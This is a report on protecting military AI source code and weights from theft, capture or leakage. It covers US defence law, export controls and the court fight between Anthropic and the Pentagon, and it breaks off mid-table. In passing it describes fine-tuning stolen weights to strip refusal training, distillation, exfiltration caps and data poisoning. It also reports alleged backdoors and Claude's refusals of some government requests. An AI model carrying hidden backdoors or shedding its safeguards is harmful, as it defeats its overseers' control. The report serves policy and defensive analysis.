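# Control of source code and model weights for military AI systems, and the risk of capture by terrorists or insurgents

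## What military AI code and weights are, and how they can be lost

A military AI system is an AI model, together with the software around it, that armed forces use in a weapon, on a network or for planning. Examples include the system that lets a drone follow a moving truck without a pilot's help and the chat-style assistant that helps a staff officer sift intelligence reports. Most of what makes these systems hard to build is stored in computer files, and anyone who obtains a copy can keep it for good. Armed forces and their suppliers therefore guard these files against rival states, dishonest or careless employees, and armed groups, meaning organised non-state groups that use force, including those called insurgents or terrorists. The danger from armed groups depends on what they could get hold of, how they could get it, and what it would add to the drones, explosives and free software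 they already have.

### Code, weights, data and know-how

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual US defence act, names five components in its definition of a military AI system: source code, the trained model's numerical parameters (its weights), details of the development methods, the development data, and the software for testing whether the system is trustworthy. The list is useful because someone who takes these components can use each one differently.

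Source code is the human-readable program that trains a model, runs it, or connects it to sensors, weapons and operators. An enemy who has only the code can study how the system behaves and look for flaws, which makes the system easier to defeat. But the code alone is not a working copy, because a program for recognising tanks, for example, cannot recognise them until training has set its weights.

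Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model without its owner's involvement, since the software for running common types of model is public. Developers of closed models keep the file private and sell only access to the model's answers, while developers of open-weight models publish it for download. An open-weight release need not include everything an open-source release would. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that Meta's Llama models include the code for running them but not the code for training them.

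A thief who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Suppliers of military models put some of their restrictions in the weights themselves. The opinion of the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic trains its model Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. A stolen copy would not include any filters that run separately on the supplier's servers. It would include the trained restrictions, but the thief could try to remove them with more training.

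Training data is the set of examples a model learned from. Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large set from battlefield footage, which volunteers and companies labelled to a common standard. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews, reports that the ministry lets vetted firms train their models on selected parts of the collection inside a protected environment, without exposing sensitive footage. Anyone who obtained only the data would still need engineers and time to train a model, but they could learn at once which vehicles and disguises the owner had seen. Testing software could similarly show an enemy which failures the owner was worried about.

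Know-how is the hardest of these to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes it as spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Such a leak would help a rival laboratory but would be almost useless to a militia without machine-learning engineers.

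Someone who had all the components of a military AI system, including its code and weights, could retrain it when an enemy changed its camouflage, adapt it to a different aircraft, and repair it when it failed. This work would amount to a weapons programme and would require the staff to run one.

### Where the weights sit

An on-board model is stored and runs inside the weapon or vehicle, so it works without a data link. Armies want this because jamming can cut the radio link, and a drone that relies on a distant computer to interpret its camera images is useless without that link. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) describes one example, the Russian V2U strike drone. Ukrainian military intelligence says that the V2U searches for and selects targets on its own, using a small Chinese-made computer built around a module from the American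 company Nvidia. The article's photograph of the drone's components illustrates the drawback of on-board models, which is that a drone flown at the enemy also carries the model file to them.

Other models run on classified networks, in data centres cut off from the public internet. Claude is the best-known case. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic made it available on a platform of the data company Palantir with a security level up to "secret". For a time it was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. A defence official told Defense One (2026) that one key reason was that Claude was the easiest to deploy on cloud networks powered by Amazon. The supplier may have little control over a model deployed this way. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the appeals court that after deployment it has no visibility into the model and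 no "kill switch". The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has since moved to remove Claude after a contract dispute.

In a third arrangement, the weights stay on the supplier's servers, and soldiers send questions and receive answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok normally work this way for the public, and Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) listed all three as in military use in unclassified settings. A government can negotiate its own walled-off version of such a service, so each contract has to be checked to see whether the models run on the supplier's servers or the customer's network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) covers classified work, but says that OpenAI deploys only through the cloud, runs the safety software itself, and puts no models on "edge devices", which are computers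 in the field, such as the one in a drone.

Model weight files vary enormously in size. A file's size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A vision model that picks out vehicles in a camera picture might have ten million weights at two bytes each, or 20 megabytes, about the size of a few phone photographs. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights at about half a byte each, or some 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates about one terabyte. A file that large is slightly easier to protect. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* explores capping how much data a server may send out, so that a thief could not get the whole file through. Such a cap would not protect source code, which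 is small, or a 20-megabyte model on a drone.

### The routes of loss

Arms-control specialists use the term "diversion" when a weapon passes from an authorised holder to an unauthorised one, by theft, bribery, loss or onward transfer. The term also suits files. Security engineers use a narrower term, "exfiltration", for copying files out of a protected network without permission.

| Route | What gets out | Who could plausibly use it |
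|---|---|---|
| Theft over a network | Code, data and weights on connected servers | States; skilled criminal groups against weaker targets |
| An insider | Whatever that person can reach, know-how included | States and rival companies; criminals with money to offer; an armed group only if it has a sympathiser in the right job |
| Physical capture | The on-board model and its program, perhaps encrypted | Any force on the battlefield can pick up the device; reading a well-protected one probably takes a state laboratory |
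| Deliberate transfer by a state | Complete systems, often with spares and instruction | Allied states; armed groups with a state sponsor |
| Publication, accidental or deliberate | Weights, sometimes code | Anyone with an internet connection |
| Copying through paid access | Some of a model's abilities, without its weights | Companies and states that can run many accounts and train a model of their own |

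The evidence behind these rows is uneven. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, although intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief can copy weights without leaving an obvious trace, and victims have reasons to keep quiet. Capture certainly happens, as when Russia captured a Hornet drone in 2026. Models are also certainly copied through paid access by distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of distillation.

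Armed groups may acquire AI mainly by means other than theft. Brookings' *Cascading chaos*, from a 2022 series on non-state armed groups, identifies two main routes, neither of which involves breaking into a weapons laboratory: the groups buy or download what is commercially available, or they receive what a state has developed and exported. The commentary predates most of today's capable open-weight models, so if anything it understates how much a group can now download.

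### Why a file is not like a rifle

A thief can steal source code or model weights by copying the files, which leaves the originals in place and working. A stock check can reveal that a rifle is missing, but the owner of copied files may learn of the theft months later or never.

Code and weights also differ from rifles in that they are easy to copy. A group that captures ten missiles can launch only ten. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying it takes only a little storage and electricity, and a thousand groups can use their copies on the same day. Much of arms control, including serial numbers, stockpile counts, inspections and postwar weapons buybacks, depends on weapons being scarce. Buying back a file does not take it out of circulation, because the seller can keep a copy.

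The owner also cannot undo the release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove the copies people have already made. The supplier of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas nobody can force a fix or a new restriction onto a copy that someone else holds.

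### What still limits a taker

A file can do harm only if someone has the equipment to run it and a use for it. A terabyte of frontier weights needs costly specialised servers, with the power supply and technicians to match. An on-board model can run on much cheaper hardware. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance module that costs around $50 to $100, including its camera and computer. An armed group could therefore run narrow models more easily than frontier models, which have the widest range of uses.

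A narrow model that steers a drone through the last stretch of an attack could make it much more accurate. CSIS's interviewees estimated that such drones hit their targets around 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent under manual control. These estimates come from soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the product, and no controlled trial supports them. Even half the claimed improvement would make a noticeable difference to a group that already flies small drones.

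Fitting a model into a military system takes longer than copying it. Even with its own engineers, the Ukrainian firm ZIR needs from several weeks to a month to fit its targeting kit to a new type of drone. A planning or intelligence model depends even more on the data and people around it. When the Pentagon was considering removing Claude, ASIS International relayed a warning that operators would have to reconfigure the data going into the models and then check that the replacements worked as expected. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, changing the model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. A thief with the weights of such a model would not have the satellite pictures or intercepted messages that make it useful.

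The need to train operators, by contrast, is a weak barrier for drones. Ukrainian soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

A stolen or captured model becomes less useful over time unless whoever took it can collect new data and retrain it. Both sides in Ukraine use decoys and camouflage to fool recognition software, and Ukrainian engineers respond by repeatedly retraining their models on new footage. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and missiles by sound, needs about a week of recordings before it can learn a new type of drone. A stolen model would stay useful for longer against an enemy who adapts slowly, or against civilians who do not adapt at all.

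One widely used Ukrainian targeting system requires a PIN before each mission, and manufacturers encrypt the on-board software. CSIS concludes that encryption preserves Ukraine's lead because an adversary can copy the hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy the software. That is plausible, but the study gives no figure for how long the encryption has held. It also reports that Ukrainian developers build on open-source vision models and that ZIR trained its software on open-source data. To the extent that these models and data are public, encryption protects only the developers' refinements, and any group with a few competent engineers could still build the basic capability.

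### Terrorists, insurgents, criminals and states

A small terrorist cell planning a single attack has little use for weights that need months of engineering. It needs something that works as delivered, so it is more likely to turn to commercial products and published models. An insurgent army that holds territory is better able to use such weights, because it may have workshops, years to experiment, and a foreign sponsor who supplies equipment and instructors.

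Criminals want money, and some have the intrusion skills that most armed groups lack. In 2021, the group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast and collected a ransom. Such a gang might steal military code to sell it or extort its owner, without intending to run it.

States can use every route in the table and have the laboratories to exploit what they take, so RAND's scale for protecting weights runs from amateurs at the bottom to the most capable states at the top. Most of the evidence on advanced AI systems concerns states or large companies, and it cannot be assumed to apply to armed groups. For example, a state's engineers may be able to take apart a captured drone computer, but this is little evidence that a militia could.

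Armed groups have mostly used cheap drones. Brookings counts 440 cases of non-state groups deploying drones, including a 2017 case in which the Islamic State group dropped an explosive on a residential complex in Iraq, and adds that the spread of drones did not depend on AI. States and armed groups also cannot always be treated as separate threats. In 2019 drones struck heavily guarded oil installations in Saudi Arabia. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, claimed the attack, but Brookings attributes it to Iran. An armed group with a state sponsor willing to share its weapons does not need to be able to steal or decrypt anything, because the sponsor can do that and hand over the result.

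## The US law on securing military AI code and weights

The main US law on securing military AI code and model weights is Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Members of Congress put much of their AI legislation in this annual act because it rarely fails to pass. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to write security standards for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys, and to make suppliers follow them as a condition of their contracts. The act sets no deadline for the standards. In December 2026 they did not appear to be in force, and the Pentagon had suspended part of the inspection programme through which Congress wanted to apply them.

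### What the section covers

The law covers technology ranging from source code and weights to training data and testing software for any AI system that the Pentagon acquires. Congress placed the duties on anyone who has an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. They therefore apply to a cloud company that only stores a model's weights, as well as to the firm that trained the model.

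Section 1513 is broader than the Pentagon's older rules for suppliers, which protect "controlled unclassified information". GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, defines this as information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company creates or possesses on its behalf, and that a law or policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. Information that a company produced for itself and keeps on its own systems does not count. A firm that trained a targeting model at its own expense and later sold the Pentagon a licence could therefore argue that the older rules do not protect the weights. Section 1513 would protect them, because its test is whether the Pentagon acquired the system.

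It is unclear whether the act covers subcontractors. A strict reading leaves them out because their agreements are with another company, not the Pentagon, although Pentagon contracts often require the main contractor to pass security duties down to them. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon "acquires" a model when it only pays to send questions to one on the supplier's servers.

The standards must address supply chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data so that the model learns something wrong). They must also address deliberate tampering, the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and their data, and insider risks. The wording on insiders refers only to the Pentagon's own workforce, so a dishonest engineer at a supplier would have to come under the item on theft. The standards must also cover staff training, continuous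 monitoring and incident reporting.

### How strict the security has to be

Congress told the Pentagon to make security proportional to the harm to national security or foreign policy if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. It did not list the locks, passwords or access rules that a supplier needs. Proportionality is a sensible test for AI, because a model's size and price are poor guides to the damage its loss would do. A 20-megabyte targeting model might need better protection than a much larger model that drafts emails.

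The act's highest security tier is for contractors whose AI would most attract capable attackers. It requires protection similar to that of "national security systems", the US legal term for government computer systems that handle classified material, serve intelligence or military command, or form part of a weapon. The Pentagon must give priority to the "most highly capable" systems. The act does not specify the number of lower tiers or, unlike RAND's scale, the kind of attacker each tier should stop.

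The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this part of the act with an AI strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, which includes the line "speed wins". They expect the Pentagon to lean towards speed, and want Congress to check that the analysis is rigorous. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, is more optimistic about cybersecurity. He agrees that the Pentagon tolerates more risk than Congress does, but says the two appear to agree on cybersecurity, since Hegseth's own description of responsible AI includes using it securely.

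### How the rules would bind contractors

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) is a Pentagon purchasing rulebook that supplies standard clauses for its contracts. Under Section 1513, the Secretary must amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the new standards. The requirements must fit the particular technology and each contractor's work, so a company that hosts a model could have different duties from the one that trains it.

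Congress wanted the Pentagon to check compliance by extending an existing programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), where feasible. CMMC has three levels, and the level that applies depends on the sensitivity of the information in a contract. The table combines GAO's account of the original plan with the current position in the Department of War's *About CMMC*.

| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Check as planned | Check since July 2026 |
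|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | 110, plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors every three years | Not required in contracts |

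The 110 requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, a standard of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and cover things like who can log in and how a company records activity on its network. They apply to ordinary business computers as much as to AI laboratories. Section 1513 would add AI-specific protections to these requirements.

According to GAO, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently applying the security measures already in their contracts. Nobody had been checking whether they did, and the Pentagon set up the CMMC certification programme in response.

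### An imagined supplier

If a company with forty employees trained a vision model to recognise armoured vehicles, and the US Army hired the company to put the model on a strike drone, Section 1513 would cover the model's training code, weights, labelled footage and test software.

The Pentagon would first have to judge how much harm the theft of the model would do. The harm could be considerable, because an enemy with the weights could test camouflage against the model until it no longer recognised the enemy's vehicles. It is harder to predict whether the company would be placed in the top tier. Its model does only one task, which makes it a poor fit for "most highly capable", but an opposing army would very much want it.

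The Pentagon would then choose requirements to suit the company's work. These might include limiting how many employees can open the weights file, recording each copy, and checking new footage for poisoned examples. If the company rented servers, the cloud provider could have its own duties. A clause in the Army contract would make all this binding.

Under the original CMMC plan, an outside assessor would have examined the company's systems every three years if the company handled defence-related controlled information. Now the company assesses itself, enters the result in a Pentagon database, and affirms every year that it still complies. It may have up to 180 days to fix certain shortcomings. If someone breaks into its network, a separate, older DFARS clause, 252.204-7012, still requires the company to report the incident, normally within 72 hours. Section 1513 adds nothing to the company's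 duties until the Pentagon finishes the new standards.

Even if the company does everything right, it could still lose control of the model once the Army starts flying the drone. If the drone comes down behind enemy lines, the company's office passwords will not help, and the protection of the weights depends on the anti-tamper measures that the designers built into the drone.

### The Pentagon's own systems and the NSA's guidance

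Section 1512 of the same act gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a Pentagon-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), from a public collection of AI laws, has the full text. The policy must address tampering, data leaks and "model extraction", which means copying a model or its abilities. It must also address malicious model files, which run hidden code when someone opens them, and inputs that make a model ignore its instructions. The policy must cover a system's whole life, so it could deal with weights on drones in the field, though the section does not mention capture.

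Section 1512 also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well the Pentagon secures its AI. The report had to cover security gaps, the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, and whether the Pentagon needs more money or legal powers. Unauthorised software matters for weights and data because a security policy does little good if staff copy sensitive material into unapproved programs.

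AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) describes a related task for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which also protects military networks. The NSA must write guidance on defending AI technology from theft by "nation-state adversaries". It must identify weak points in advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain where access would help a rival most. The agency can share the guidance with companies in classified or unclassified form. The section sets no deadline and does not require companies to follow the guidance.

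SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* describes a separate Senate proposal that would have the NSA's AI security centre write a similar guide, one that explicitly addresses model-weight theft and insiders. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), British, Australian and New Zealand agencies joined the NSA in May 2025 in recommending ways to keep AI data secure and free from tampering. Those recommendations predate Section 6601 and are about data more than weights, and unlike Section 1513, they were never meant to become contract terms.

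### What existed by December 2026

Section 1513 required the Pentagon to update the congressional defence committees on its progress by 16 June 2026, the same day the department-wide policy was due. The update, the policy and the August report all appear not to be public. This is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed its deadlines, because the act requires it to send the update and the report to committees but not to publish them. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the security of military weights has improved.

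The NSA has renamed its centre to match the administration's new term for AI. The agency's page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes the centre's work as promoting good security practices and protecting training data and models from theft, but does not mention guidance under Section 6601.

The first phase of CMMC, which relies on self-assessment, began in November 2025. The second phase was due to introduce outside certification on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, reports that the Pentagon cited prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for such a shortage.

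A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms. By September the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of the respondents supported the pause. This is unsurprising because the respondents were contractors, who would have paid for the inspections. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that the programme should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October.

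The 110 requirements remain in place during the pause, and the Pentagon still conducts some assessments itself. But most companies that would have faced an outside inspector are back to checking themselves, roughly the arrangement the inspector general found inadequate in 2019. The pause also complicates Section 1513, in which Congress told the Pentagon to build on CMMC where feasible, because the Pentagon is now rebuilding CMMC.

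The 2027 defence act may add to existing law, but it was not yet law itself in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December. *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day and that differences remained. Section 234 of the House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a pilot programme for automated tools that manage the security of data in AI systems. Such tools typically search for sensitive data and check who can reach it, which could help the Pentagon find stray copies of training data. A pilot would not impose general duties on suppliers.

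An earlier House draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, went further on reporting by proposing a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities throughout the Pentagon. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) notes that the plan provided for protected disclosures but left other details vague. The programme could help protect model weights by revealing thefts and near misses. The same draft proposed a framework for deploying AI models quickly, which could weaken that protection by leaving less time for security checks.

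### Export controls on code and weights

Section 1513 governs how a supplier guards its files, and export law governs who may receive them. The oldest export controls are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers. They cover weapons on an official list, along with software and technical data directly related to those weapons. The regulations developed around hardware and blueprints, but weights trained for a listed weapon fit most naturally under software or technical data.

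These rules define "export" broadly enough that the imagined drone company would generally need a licence to email its weights to a foreign partner, or to let a foreign engineer read the source code in its American office. The public vision model it started from would usually be free of these controls, because US export law largely exempts software that anyone can already download.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control the most powerful general-purpose models as well. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion created an entry on the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to much of the world. The rule exempted published weights, because licensing the export of files already on the internet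 would achieve little.

Such a rule would have had no effect on a typical drone model. Running a small vision model on one picture might take ten billion operations, and training it on that picture takes about three times as many. Training on thirty million pictures, counting repeats, would therefore take around 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. The rule was meant to keep frontier models from rival states, and a control based on computing power will not cover a small model, however useful it is in a weapon.

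On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. It promised a replacement, but the guidance it issued that day dealt mainly with advanced chips. The withdrawal left frontier model weights without the export control the Bureau had designed for them, though the arms-export rules on weapons software still applied.

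Later policy has also moved away from licensing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promotes the use of AI for cyber defence. Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* says the order explicitly rejects the idea that security requires a new licensing regime for AI development. The order does not settle how exports of model weights are controlled, since developing a model and exporting it are separate activities. But it makes contract terms like those in Section 1513 more important, because the government can impose them on its suppliers without licensing the whole industry.

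### Criticisms of the law

The lack of a deadline is the easiest criticism to support. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, points out that CMMC also began with a provision in a defence act and took years to come into effect. Congress passed that provision in December 2019, and the resulting contract rule took effect in November 2025. At the same pace, the AI standards would reach contracts in late 2031. They might come faster, since the Pentagon can build on existing rules, but CMMC's troubles this year make that less likely. The one advantage of having no deadline is that it leaves time to consult the companies that understand how weights are stored and used. Congress would have done better to set a date for a first version and let the Pentagon revise it.

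The cost to small firms is another serious objection. According to GAO, the defence industry has about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small. The Pentagon estimated that a CMMC assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, and a company may have to spend much more on bringing its computers up to standard. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion, and says that government research suggested the policy would drive many companies out of defence work. A forty-person drone firm facing a six-figure assessment bill could decide not to bid for a contract.

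Still, a small firm's weights are as easy to copy as a large firm's, and attackers have reason to look for the weaker target. Section 1513 calls for requirements that fit each company's technology and work, so the Pentagon can reduce costs without ignoring this risk. It could, for example, let small suppliers train and store models on secure government servers. That would cost public money, but probably less than making thousands of companies build their own secure systems.

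Another criticism is that the law is designed mainly with hostile states in mind. This is true of Section 6601, which refers to states by name, but Section 1513 uses the wider term "cyber threat actors" and does not exclude criminals or armed groups. The focus on states does little harm when it comes to theft over a network, since defences that can stop a foreign intelligence service should also stop a militia or a criminal gang.

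Section 1513 places its duties on contractors, which is more of a problem for battlefield losses, because by the time an enemy picks up a drone, soldiers have had it for weeks or months. The act does call for physical security and protection against theft, so the Pentagon could write standards that require encryption on the drone itself or limit which version of a model goes to the front, but Congress required neither. Nor did it require any plan for what to do after a loss, such as retraining the model so that the captured copy is less useful to an enemy trying to fool the new version.

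## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over who controls a military model

Section 1513 deals mainly with people who might steal a supplier's model or tamper with it. In March 2026 the Pentagon treated a supplier itself as the threat when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's Claude model was then running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The dispute began over contract terms, but in court both sides had to explain how much control a company keeps over a model once the military has a copy.

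### How the dispute began

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed these customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then an agreement worth up to $200 million.

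In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

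On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March, and a day later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

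### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic challenged the designation under an older Pentagon purchasing law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, before Judge Lin in California. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the 2018 law covers the risk of similar acts by "any person", which gives the government more latitude.

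On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about covert sabotage to open contract negotiations. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

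The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a national security risk. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair hearing. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the two laws are separate, the California ruling did not undo this one, and the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them.

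On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court did not appear to have decided by early December.

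### Can a supplier be a security risk?

The government's reasoning comes largely from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude while the military was relying on it, and that the company had become too hostile to trust.

Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might contain backdoors, and that it could "drift" as the company fed it new data. Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it has no access to that copy and no "kill switch". The weights do not change on their own. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether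 to install it. In court the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models.

The government fell back on the better argument that Anthropic could shape a model before delivering it. Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a diary of the July hearing before Judge Lin, records the government's concern about undisclosed guardrails built into the model. Nobody can read a model's refusals from its weights, and testers find only the behaviour they think to test for. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao had raised the unpredictability of this "black box" at the appeal hearing in May. Their ruling then relied on Claude's trained restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

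Judge Lin found the refusals less persuasive. The incident the government repeatedly cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, and did not claim to have found sabotage. Most damagingly, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model, so a concern about hidden training would apply equally to every closed model the Pentagon buys.

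The military's dependence on Claude is easier to establish. The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk but gave itself six months to remove it. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, citing the need to secure "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Anthropic said it would provide its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, until the switch was complete. Dependence on one company is a good reason to have a replacement ready, but it is not evidence that the company would sabotage its own product.

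The remaining issue was trust. Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations, quarrelling with the Pentagon in public, and questioning Claude's use in a live operation. The "approval role" was a proposal, at a meeting in December 2025, that the Pentagon call Anthropic when it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander would have good reason to reject that. The questioning was a remark by one executive to a software vendor. Anthropic took no action to stop the operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

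Judge Henderson also said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic, and her dissent was about the legal definition of a supply chain risk. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a pro-administration think tank, complains that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a fair objection to Anthropic's terms, but the Pentagon could have acted on it by declining to sign, and Judge Lin accepted that it was free to do so.

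### Four ways to host a model

A supplier's power depends heavily on where the weights are and who may access them. There are four basic arrangements, though contracts can mix them. Claude Gov is closest to the one in which the model runs on the military's network, but the contract or encryption stops the military from copying or retraining it.

| Arrangement | Who can update it | Who can inspect it | Who can switch it off | Who could leak it |
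|---|---|---|---|---|
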